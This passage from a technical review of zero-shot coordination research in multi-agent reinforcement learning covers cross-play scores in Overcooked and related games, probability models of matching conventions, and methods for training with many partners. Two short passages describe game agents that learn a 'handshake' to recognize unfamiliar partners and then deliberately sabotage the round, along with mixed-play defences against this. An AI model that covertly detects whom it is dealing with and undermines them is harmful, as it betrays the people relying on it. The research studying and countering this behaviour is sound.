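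A comparison of learning rules in Overcooked shows how training can make agents worse partners for strangers. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained twelve pairs of agents with each rule in a small kitchen. The rules included MAPPO, a widely used method designed by people, and Disco103, which a learning system had developed on single-player tasks. They then tested each agent with ten unfamiliar partners.

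| | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with own partner | 18.49 | 2.81 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, before training | 12.80 | 13.34 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, after training | 2.99 | 9.96 |
| Time spent colliding or blocked, before training | 10% | 10% |
| Time spent colliding or blocked, after training | 28% | 13% |

Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO locks partners into rigid patterns of movement, while Disco103 keeps them flexible. The results support the first claim better than the second. MAPPO agents clearly learned behavior that worked with their own partners but interfered with others. But Disco103 agents had learned little about making soup, and they too were worse partners after training than before. Two of the unfamiliar partners were scripted programs that could do every part of the job. With these, untrained agents scored about 64, Disco103 agents 47 and MAPPO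 agents 11. Disco103 agents may have done better than MAPPO agents with unfamiliar partners mostly because training had changed them less.

The ten partners were also a mixture of trained agents, imitators and scripts, so the scores don't measure how often two MAPPO runs produce the same convention. A second task, navigation, helps to show where the trouble comes from, because each agent is assigned its own goal and partners can't differ over how to divide the work. A round is complete when every agent is at its goal, and MAPPO agents completed 94.5% of rounds with their own partners and 95.0% with unfamiliar ones.

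*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost perfect agreement between training runs. The researchers first trained a program to imitate human drivers in one city, then had copies of it practise together on a map of another. They rewarded the copies for reaching a goal and penalised them for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty kept their behaviour close to the original imitation.

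Wang and colleagues did this with five seeds for each of three moves between cities and tested all 25 pairings of the five. In the move from Boston to Singapore, one set of programs reached their goals 94.3% of the time in both self-play and cross-play. They tested programs from many stages of training, and the two success rates never differed by more than half a percentage point in any of the three moves.

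The seeds are unlikely to have agreed by luck. If there were one two-way convention to settle and each seed chose at random, all five would agree one time in 16, and they would agree in all three moves one time in 4,096. Wang and colleagues credit the shared starting point and the penalty for straying from it, which makes sense given the saddle point. Runs that start well to one side of the border and stay there don't need chance to break a tie between conventions. The map also specified the direction of traffic, so no run had to choose a side of the road.

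However, there may have been few conventions to disagree about. The typical test scene from Singapore had three vehicles, only half of them moving, and under 1% of journeys there involved a collision, even in self-play. Cross-play among programs trained from scratch on the same maps would show how much of the agreement came from the shared starting point. Wang and colleagues also tested their programs among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys, and the programs succeeded less often. They suggest that the programs had learned to rely on others giving way. But replayed vehicles can't react, so this test can't separate a clash of conventions from the effect of an unresponsive partner.

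All of these tests use seeds to stand in for independent teams of designers, although real teams would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Yokai agents with 22 variants of one method. They kept the 11 variants whose agents played well enough, with eight seeds each. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, so changing the code added little if any disagreement. The method was designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary self-play.

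Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores form clusters instead of spreading evenly around the average. One would expect this if pairs either share a convention or don't, so a test with two or three seeds can easily miss a cluster.

### How often two independent picks fit

If training runs are independent and each is equally likely to pick any valid division, then how often an agent from one run fits an agent from another depends on the task.

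Two agents, red and blue, must end on different destinations out of m. Red from run A is equally likely to have learned any of the m destinations, and so is blue from run B, so they clash with probability 1/m and fit with probability 1 − 1/m. Adding destinations makes a fit more likely, even though it also increases the number of divisions. With two destinations there are 2 divisions and the agents fit half the time, and with ten there are 90 divisions and they fit 90% of the time.

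**Meeting.** If the two agents must instead go to the same destination, they fit with probability 1/m, so adding destinations makes a fit less likely. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this figure, using 20 pairs of agents trained to meet at one of four landmarks spaced evenly around a circle. Over 20 recorded rounds, thirteen pairs always met at the same landmark, and the other seven divided their meetings between two. The most frequent choice was west for seven pairs, south for six, east for four and north for three. Of the 190 possible comparisons between two pairs, 45 (24%) give the same most frequent landmark, very close to the 25% expected if all four were equally likely.

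Groups of four self-play runs covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks, which led Teiletche and colleagues to describe their agents as collapsing onto a few conventions. Chance is enough to explain the gaps without any bias in the training, because four independent picks with every landmark equally likely would cover an average of 2.7.

Two agents, red and blue, must visit k destinations between them, with each visiting half. Red can have any of C(k, k/2) shares, and only one contains exactly the destinations blue doesn't visit. The probability that their shares fit is therefore 1/C(k, k/2), which is 1 in 6 for four destinations and 1 in 252 for ten.

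A misfit here is only partial. Red from run A and blue from run B each visit a given destination with probability 1/2. Both skip it with probability 1/4, so the pair covers three quarters of the destinations on average, however many there are.

**Covering every destination when shares can be unequal.** If one agent may do more than the other, and runs pick all 2^k divisions equally often, each destination independently has a 3/4 chance of a visit, so the agents cover all k destinations with probability (3/4)^k. For ten destinations this is 5.6%, compared with 0.4% for equal shares, even though there are 1,024 possible divisions instead of 252. The extra fits come from unequal shares that overlap, which means both agents visit some of the same destinations.

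**Matching an exact order.** Now suppose that the agents split the k destinations equally and that blue can work only with a partner that visits its half in the same order as blue's training partner. Red could have learned any of k!/(k/2)! ordered lists, and only one works with blue. The agents fit with probability (k/2)!/k!, or 1 in 30,240 for ten destinations.

Some tasks with strict timing are a little easier because they rule out some lists. In the earlier example, A and C together earn one reward, and B and D together earn another. Red can't take both places in a pair, so only 8 of its 12 possible lists can earn both rewards. Two runs therefore fit one time in 8 instead of one time in 12.

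When n agents from n different training runs must each go to a different one of n destinations, their choices can combine in n^n ways, and n! of those fit. The probability of a fit is therefore n!/n^n, which is 22% for three agents and about 1 in 2,756 for ten. For large teams, each extra agent divides the chance by roughly 2.7.

The result is very different if a single newcomer joins n − 1 agents that trained together. The team leaves one destination free, and the newcomer goes there with probability 1/n. A newcomer who joins nine such agents therefore fits one time in ten.

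| Task | Chance of a fit | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 6 | Size 10 | Valid plans at size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents choose different destinations out of m | 1 − 1/m | 50% | 75% | 83% | 90% | 90 |
| Two agents meet at one of m destinations | 1/m | 50% | 25% | 17% | 10% | 10 |
| Two agents cover k destinations, equal shares | 1/C(k, k/2) | 50% | 17% | 5% | 0.4% | 252 |
| Two agents cover k destinations, any shares | (3/4)^k | 56% | 32% | 18% | 5.6% | 1,024 |
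| Equal shares, exact order | (k/2)!/k! | 50% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 3,628,800 |
| n agents from n runs, one destination each | n!/n^n | 50% | 9.4% | 1.5% | 0.04% | 3,628,800 |
| One newcomer joins n − 1 agents from one run | 1/n | 50% | 25% | 17% | 10% | 3,628,800 |

The last three rows have the same number of valid plans at size 10, but the chance of a fit ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30,240. The number of plans is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to work with a stranger. That difficulty depends on the share of mixed pairs or teams that still do the job.

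These figures change if runs favour some divisions. Any shared preference helps two agents that must meet, but it can hurt two that must separate. Suppose there are ten destinations, and one is so easy to find that either red or blue takes it in every run, each half the time. If red comes from one run and blue from another, both go there a quarter of the time. Counting clashes at the other destinations too, they fit 72% of the time instead of 90%. Different preferences for red and blue would help, for instance if each usually took a destination on its own side.

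### What a misfit costs

The chance of a fit is only half of the calculation. If a fit earns V, a misfit earns M, and agents fit with probability f, their average cross-play score is

fV + (1 − f)M.

In the Dual Destination game this is (191 − 100)/2 = 45.5 points, less than a quarter of what each agent earns with its own partner.

Forkel and colleagues give an example in which the penalty for a mismatch determines whether a convention is worth having. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 points if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they earn 1 point. Self-play leads to one of the first two actions, since these earn the most with a partner that does the same. Agents from separate runs then match half the time and average (2 − 2)/2 = 0 points, so they would do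 better if they always chose the third action. If a mismatch earned 0 points instead, the number of conventions and the chance of a match would stay the same, but the agents would average 1 point, as much as they would get from the third action.

Partial credit matters in the same way. Two agents that each cover five of ten destinations fit in only one of 252 pairings. If the team earns a point for each destination visited, they still average 7.5 points out of 10, and this proportion doesn't fall as destinations are added. If the team earns its 10 points only for a complete set, the average is 0.04. Similarly, ten agents from ten separate runs almost never occupy all ten destinations, but they occupy 6.5 on average.

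In Lewis's signalling game with n equally likely states, a sender and a receiver from separate runs have the same signalling system with probability 1/n!. On average they get exactly one state right, whatever n is, so they succeed 1/n of the time. For ten states that is 10%, the same as if the receiver ignored the signal and guessed.

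## Telling incompatible conventions from unfamiliar situations

Two agents can score poorly in cross-play without having learned conflicting conventions. One may be bad at the task, or both may be good at it but lead each other into situations that neither met in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two causes from a clash of conventions, and argues that one of the most popular tests of coordination mostly measures how agents handle unfamiliar situations.

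Weak agents are the easiest to spot, because they also score badly with the partners they trained with. Unfamiliar situations are harder to detect. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the situations an agent meets depend partly on its partner, so they change when the partner does. In the Dual Destination game, a red agent whose partner always went down has never seen blue on the upper square, so its training gives it no reason to prefer any action when blue is there.

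One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a single strategy would have worked with every partner. If so, the partners' conventions don't conflict, and the agent just hadn't learned that strategy.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which unfamiliarity is the only problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N light bulbs then comes on. Bob sees the bulb but not the pet, and guesses which pet it was. They earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

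Each button controls two bulbs. If Alice presses button a (counting from 0), bulb 2a comes on for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb means a cat whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

Ten pairs of Alice and Bob, trained separately by self-play, all succeeded with their own partners and failed with others. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob had learned about only a few bulbs. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random. This Bob had seen every bulb, and it scored perfectly with all ten self-play Alices.

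If each Alice settles on one random button for each pet, and each Bob does no better than a coin toss when he sees an unfamiliar bulb, an Alice and a Bob from separate runs average 10/N points, because they gain only when Alice presses a button that Bob knows. With ten buttons, they average 1 point instead of 10. Strangers in the ten-lever game also average a tenth of the full reward, but no strategy can do better in that game. In the Button Game, the cross-play score falls as N increases and the number of ways to play grows, yet one simple rule for Bob works with all of those ways.

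### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted the video game Overcooked to test how well trained agents work with people. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen, and both can see all of it. A round lasts 400 steps. At every step, each cook moves in one of four directions, stays put or interacts with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points.

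The table describes the five standard layouts, drawing on Carroll and colleagues and on *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

| Layout | Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with one pot | Staying out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two areas, one closer to the onions and one closer to the serving counter | Doing the jobs that suit each side |
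| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring-shaped corridor | Moving in compatible directions |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving counter on the other | Passing things across the counter |
| Counter Circuit | A larger loop around a counter | Seeing that it is quicker to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round |

Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did much worse with a model of human play than with themselves. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the gap. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online, and found that even in Cramped Room a person could confuse them by leaving plates on several counters. The agents then stood in a corner, or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. This behavior does not seem to be a different convention for making soup.

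But unfamiliarity can't explain everything. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that works out a new joint plan after every step. Such a program can plan from any situation, so none is unfamiliar to it. Its score still fell sharply when it was paired with the model of human play, in both layouts where they could run it. The program's plans assumed an efficient partner, and people often move inefficiently.

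### Practising from situations that strangers create

To measure how much of the trouble comes from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each layout by ordinary self-play, and ten more whose rounds began in unusual places. They paired every agent with every other and saved every tenth state of the games in a shared pool. Each agent then practised with a copy of itself, starting every round from a random state in the pool. They repeated this procedure ten times during training so the pool reflected the agents' current behaviour.

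The total amount of practice was the same as in ordinary self-play, and agents from different runs never trained together. An agent only had to continue playing from situations that mismatched pairs had reached. The scores below are averages over 500 rounds.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, other runs | With the pool, own partner | With the pool, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
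| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, separately trained agents worked together well from the start. Gessler and colleagues think this is because these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. Forced Coordination gives the clearest evidence of unfamiliarity. Some pairs there had failed completely. With the pool, every pair did well, even though the agents had barely improved with their own partners.

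Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked comes largely from poor coverage of states, and that the game is therefore not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. This seems too strong for two of the layouts, since the gap shrank only from 118 to 71 points in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Agents in both layouts also scored higher with their own partners, so some of the rise in cross-play scores came from greater skill at the task.

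Practice of this kind can also make up for a real clash of conventions. In the Dual Destination game, suppose that red and blue both go to the upper square. Agents that practise from this position will learn that one of them should leave, but which one is again arbitrary. Suppose that each run settles this separately for each square, and that an agent that leaves always goes to the other square. If red and blue come from different runs, there are three possible outcomes:

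- Half the time, exactly one leaves and the collision is resolved.
- A quarter of the time, neither leaves and they are stuck.
- A quarter of the time, both leave and collide again on the other square, where exactly one leaves half the time.

After a collision, the agents therefore end up on different squares with probability 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Since they avoid a collision half the time, their overall chance of ending up on different squares rises from 50% to 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or 81%. Their original conventions conflict as much as before, but they have learned to recover. Something similar may have happened in Coordination Ring, where two cooks who circle in opposite directions meet head-on.

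The ten runs also aren't fully independent, because they share a pool of saved states. If most agents circle clockwise, most of those states will have cooks partway through a clockwise circuit, and all ten agents will practise from them. Independent teams of designers wouldn't share a pool, so the method is better as a diagnostic test than as a way to achieve zero-shot coordination.

More recent work suggests that agents do develop different conventions in Overcooked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares how trained agents act in the same Counter Circuit situation, in which a cook is holding an onion just below the right-hand pot. The agents behaved differently, and the paper describes this as evidence of distinct conventions. The difference only partly supports that conclusion, because different actions can still be compatible, as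 red's three routes to the upper square are.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) also uses cross-play states, but to discourage sabotage. To get a varied set of agents, some researchers train each new agent to score badly with the existing ones. The new agent can then learn to recognize when it is playing with one of them and deliberately spoil the game. If some of its practice with its own partner also starts from states reached with the existing agents, it can no longer tell from the situation who its partner is, and sabotage lowers its reward.

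### Kitchens with hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues then designed OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which familiarity with every situation isn't enough. It has several ingredients, and a sign shows which recipe to cook. In their experiments, each cook could see only two cells in any direction and started each round in a random position. A correct dish earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. Without the penalty, a cook with access to everything could ignore its partner and make the two recipes in turn.

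They made three types of kitchen, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The cooks need to share information about the recipe in all of them, but have different ways to do it:

- **Grounded Coordination.** A cook who can see the sign can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, at a small cost in points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but the cooks find out when a delivery was correct, so they could work out a code by trial and error during the round.
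- **Demo Cook.** The cooks have neither a button nor feedback, but one can show the other what to make by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Self-play agents usually invented a code for the recipe, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Agents from another run may use the same signal for the other recipe. Both have seen an ingredient on that counter many times, so they won't learn by practising from that state that a new partner means something different by it. If half of all pairs understood each other and the other half cooked the wrong dish just as efficiently, their scores would average zero.

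Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods: ordinary self-play, self-play from the shared pool, Other-Play, and Fictitious Co-Play. Other-Play relabels the ingredients at random during training so that arbitrary codes stop working. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages. Each cell below gives the score with an agent's own partner, followed by the score with partners from other runs.

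| Layout | Self-play | With the pool | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
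| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

The pool made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where cross-play rose from 36 to 112. This makes sense because an onion in the pot indicates much the same about the recipe whoever put it there. In the other five kitchens, the pool raised cross-play by at most 38 points, and the agents still did far better with their own partners than with strangers.

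Other-Play beat ordinary self-play with strangers in all six kitchens, but never scored above 62. Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive average in every kitchen. It also had some of the smallest gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, but mainly because its agents scored so little with their own partners, and a small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population might have helped, and that a copy of itself may be an unfamiliar partner for an agent trained this way.

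Even in OvercookedV2, some of the difficulty depends on how agents see the kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the simple Demo Cook test. Their main change was to centre the view on the agent, whereas Gessler and colleagues had placed what an agent sees on a blank map of the whole kitchen. Other-Play agents then scored 116.8 with strangers instead of 47. With the original view, agents had developed extra conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen, which relabelling ingredients does not prevent. A gap remained, as ordinary self-play agents scored 167.6 with their own partners and 104.2 with strangers. Benintendi and colleagues did not rerun the other five kitchens.

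### Sorting agents into conventions

If some pairs still fail, the cross-play scores can show which agents follow the same convention. Suppose four agents have learned the Dual Destination game and each can play either colour. Agents 1 and 2 go up as red and down as blue, while agents 3 and 4 do the reverse. Writing 1 for a fit and 0 for a misfit gives this matrix:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
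|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of the methods Sriraman and colleagues use is *spectral clustering*. They add up the squared differences between two agents' rows to get d², and define the agents' closeness as e^(−d²). Agents 1 and 2 have identical rows, so their closeness is 1. The rows of agents 1 and 3 differ by 1 in all four places, so d² = 4 and their closeness is about 0.02. Spectral clustering treats closeness as the strength of a link in a network, and divides the network where the links are weakest.

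The same numbers can be used to estimate how many groups there are. After each row of the closeness table is divided by its sum, the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which multiplying by the table scales certain lists of numbers) are 1, 0.96, 0 and 0. Two values near 1, followed by a sharp drop, indicate two groups.

Ni and colleagues measure similarity more directly. They add the two scores that pairs A and B get when they swap partners, then divide by the sum of the scores the pairs get with their own partners. Their clustering program then determines the number of groups.

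Sriraman and colleagues' other method, *matrix factorization*, gives each agent i a degree of membership Z_is, between 0 and 1, in each convention s. Each convention has a weight w_s, the score that two full members earn together. The predicted score for agents i and j is the sum of Z_is × w_s × Z_js over all conventions. In matrix form this is ZWZᵀ, where W is a *diagonal* matrix, with the weights on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If agents 1 and 2 are full members of one convention, agents 3 and 4 are full members of another, and both weights are 1, the formula reproduces the matrix above exactly.

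It can't do so when agents know only one role. Suppose agents 1 and 2 always go up, and agents 3 and 4 always go down, whichever colour they play:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 4** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spectral clustering finds the same two groups as before, since agents 1 and 2 still have identical rows. Factorization fails because agent 1 earns nothing with a copy of itself, so the sum of Z_1s² × w_s must be zero. If no weight is negative, every term must be zero, so agent 1 can't belong to any convention with a positive weight. The formula then predicts that agent 1 also earns nothing with agent 3, but they coordinate perfectly. The factorization with the smallest squared error puts 0.5 in every cell, as if all four agents followed one mediocre convention.

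A W with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere would fix this, because members of one group could then work with members of the other. Each group would be a role, and the two together would make a convention. Sriraman and colleagues say their test tasks roughly meet the assumptions of the diagonal version. Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing trained pairs, which already contain both roles.

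Sriraman and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing the wrong number of groups. They used a matching game with four equally good conventions. Two could be carried out with only one action each, one with two different actions, and one with six. Self-play mostly found the convention with six. They sorted the trained agents into groups and trained a new agent with partners drawn equally from each group. When the grouping was accurate, the new agent scored about 40% higher with a balanced set of test partners. Choosing too few groups reduced the benefit for every grouping method, while choosing too many did less harm to factorization than to the others. Even with the wrong number of groups, every method did better than no grouping.

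No method can find a convention that none of the trained agents follow. If a task had 24 equally likely conventions, as when four agents divide four destinations, ten runs would include only about eight of them on average. A table of pairs is also not enough for a team of four, because whether two agents are compatible can depend on what the other two do. Filling each of the four positions with an agent from any of the ten runs would give 10⁴ = 10,000 teams.

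Clear groups don't prove that conventions conflict, either. In the Button Game, players from runs that chose the same buttons do well together and badly with everyone else, so their scores can also form neat blocks. To test for a conflict, researchers would need to train one agent with all the groups, as Gessler and colleagues did with Bob, and see whether it can do well with each group from the first move.

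### Whether changing only the seed is too easy

Wolski and colleagues found in August 2026 that changing the code as well as the seed made almost no difference to cross-play scores, which suggests that changing only the seed doesn't make the test too easy. Their variants of the code differed in details such as the type of network, its number of layers, its starting weights and how the learning rate changed during training. The 95% confidence intervals for the average score were 4.61 to 5.17 with partners from the same variant and 4.75 to 4.94 with partners from other variants, so there could be a small penalty for changing the code but not a large one.

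To avoid mistaking weak play for a clash of conventions, Wolski and colleagues discarded every variant with an average self-play score below 5, but in one variant they kept, three of the eight seeds still produced clearly worse agents than the rest. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 18 include at least one of those three, so a minority of weak agents can affect most of the cross-play results. Wolski and colleagues used each agent in only one pairing per variant, which gives more reliable margins of error. Checking each agent's own self-play score would address the weak agents more directly.

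The method they tested was Other-Play, and ordinary self-play may be more sensitive to the details of training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also trained ten ordinary self-play agents for each of the original Overcooked kitchens. In three of the four kitchens below, their agents scored about the same with their own partners as Gessler and colleagues' agents did, but much less with strangers:

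| Layout | Own partner, Gessler | Own partner, Kang | Other runs, Gessler | Other runs, Kang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 253 | 257 | 187 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 287 | 96 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 200 | 138 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 158 | 59 | 32 |

Kang and colleagues trained their agents for 30 million steps, and Gessler and colleagues trained theirs for 10 million. Other settings may also have differed. One possible cause is the weight on the entropy bonus. Forkel and colleagues report that earlier Overcooked studies set it between 0.005 and 0.1, while their own cross-play scores could keep improving as the weight increased to 0.5.

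## Training with many partners

An agent that practises with one partner learns one convention, so an obvious remedy is to give it more partners. Most methods that do this have two stages. Researchers first train a *partner population*, a set of agents to practise with. They then train one new agent to do as well as it can on average with partners drawn from that set. If π is the new agent's strategy and π1 to πK are the partners, the second stage looks for the π that maximizes

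[J(π, π1) + J(π, π2) + … + J(π, πK)] / K.

An agent trained with many partners learns a best response to the whole population. In the Dual Destination game, suppose half of the blue partners go up and half go down. A red agent that always goes up averages 45.5 points. If red waits until blue reaches a green square and then walks to the other one, both are in place after six steps. The team then earns 182 points with either kind of partner. Practicing with both kinds therefore teaches red to watch blue, which it would have no reason to do if it practiced with only one kind.

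### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents on a version of Overcooked, changing only the random seed, because they wanted the agents to learn different conventions. They trained the agents separately because agents that all practise with one another tend to settle on a single way of playing. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end, so that the earlier versions could serve as less skilled partners. A new agent then practised with all 96 saved partners, which no longer learned, so only the new agent could adapt. They called this method Fictitious Co-Play.

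To find out how much the earlier versions mattered, they trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table gives the number of soups delivered in a round, averaged over five kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all saved versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

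Both agents practised with 32 finished partners, yet one delivered less than half as many soups as the other when paired with the human model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising with weak partners rather than from meeting more conventions. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble in Overcooked, since weak partners create many such situations. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play also scored higher than an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

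### Partners that clash

Separate training runs can repeatedly arrive at the same convention, so Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, looked for partners that do badly when paired with one another. Their method, LIPO, trains several teams at once, rewarding each team for scoring well together and penalizing it when its members score well with members of other teams. Agents can move differently and still be interchangeable, as with red's three routes to the upper square, but two agents that can't work together must differ in a way that affects cooperation.

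LIPO can still produce agents with the same preference. Charakorn and colleagues describe eight agents from a single run in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Two preferred to make chopped lettuce, and another two preferred tomato and carrot salad.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) also reports a more serious problem, deliberate sabotage. An agent must recognize strangers before it can sabotage them, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls a test for this a *handshake*. In the paper's example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the round. Its training partner picks the plate up, but if a new partner leaves it there, the cook sabotages the rest of the round. The two teams may make soup in exactly the same way, yet their cross-play score suggests a clash of conventions.

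Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, discourages this with *mixed play*. CoMeDi adds agents to the population one at a time. For each new agent π, it finds the existing agent π* that works best with π, and trains π to maximize

J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJ_M(π, π*).

The first term rewards π for playing well with a copy of itself, and the second penalizes it for playing well with π*. The last term is the score from mixed play, which works as follows:

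1. A round starts with moves drawn at random from π's normal play with its copy and from its play with π*. These moves don't count towards the score.
2. At a random moment, and without any signal, the round switches to π playing only with its copy.
3. From then on, π earns the ordinary reward.

A misplaced plate that nobody picks up no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, so sabotage becomes risky.

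The weight β must be neither too small nor too large. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a game in which two players on a short line try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, and a perfect score is 2. They first trained one agent normally, then trained a second to clash with it. Without mixed play, one of the two agents stepped off the line in 16% of their rounds together. With β = 0.25, neither stepped off, but the second agent scored only 1.81 with a copy of itself. With β = 0.5, it scored a perfect 2. With β = 1, the two agents played together perfectly in 24% of rounds, so the second was no longer very different from the first.

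They then built a population of eight conventions for Coordination Ring, the narrow Overcooked kitchen, and trained a final agent partly to imitate all eight. With 25 human partners, it served an average of 3.68 dishes. An agent built without mixed play served 2.48, and an ordinary self-play agent served 2.08. People paired with a human expert served 3.25. Twenty of the 25 people played mostly in the style of the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three were closest to the eighth and two to the third. Nobody kept to one convention throughout, so the other conventions may have helped at times.

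Later work has changed both stages. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* notes that training all the partners at once, as LIPO does, can be unstable, and that adding them one at a time is more stable. *Robust And Diverse Multi-agent Learning Via Rational Policy Gradient* rules out sabotage by requiring every agent's strategy to be the best one for some possible partner. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) criticizes separating the two stages, because the first can then produce partners without regard to what the new agent still needs to learn. Other researchers vary the environment along with the partners, or use partners that adapt.

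### How many runs it takes to meet every convention

Suppose a task has N conventions and each training run is equally likely to find any of them. The first run always finds a new one. Once the population contains i conventions, the next run finds a new one with probability (N − i)/N, so the average wait is N/(N − i) runs. Adding up the waits from i = 0 to i = N − 1 gives

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

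When n agents divide n destinations, N is n!. The table shows what this means for teams of two to six.

| Agents | Conventions | Average runs to meet them all | Runs for a 90% chance of having met a stranger's convention | Share met in 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 13 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 91 | 55 | 74% |
| 5 | 120 | 644 | 276 | 23% |
| 6 | 720 | 5,153 | 1,657 | 4% |

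The fourth column is usually more useful. K runs include a random stranger's convention with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^K, so a population can have nearly all the conventions long before it has the last few. But even the number in this column grows roughly in proportion to N. Saving each run at several stages doesn't help much, because the saved versions of an agent usually share its convention or haven't formed one yet.

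If some conventions are rarer than others, it takes more training runs to meet them all. With two conventions, it takes 3 runs on average if they are equally common, but 8.1 if one appears in seven runs out of eight. Whether this matters depends on who the strangers are. If they come from the same training method, they will seldom use the rare convention either, and three runs will include a stranger's convention 91% of the time, compared with 88% when the two are equally common. If the strangers are people, or agents trained in another way, most of them may use a convention that is rare in training.

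Methods that look for clashes try to avoid finding the same convention twice. If CoMeDi never repeated a convention, it would need 24 runs to find 24 conventions instead of about 91. However, it compares each new agent with every earlier one, which requires 276 comparisons for 24 conventions and 258,840 for 720. It may also run out of conventions that training can easily find.

### Serving many conventions with few responses

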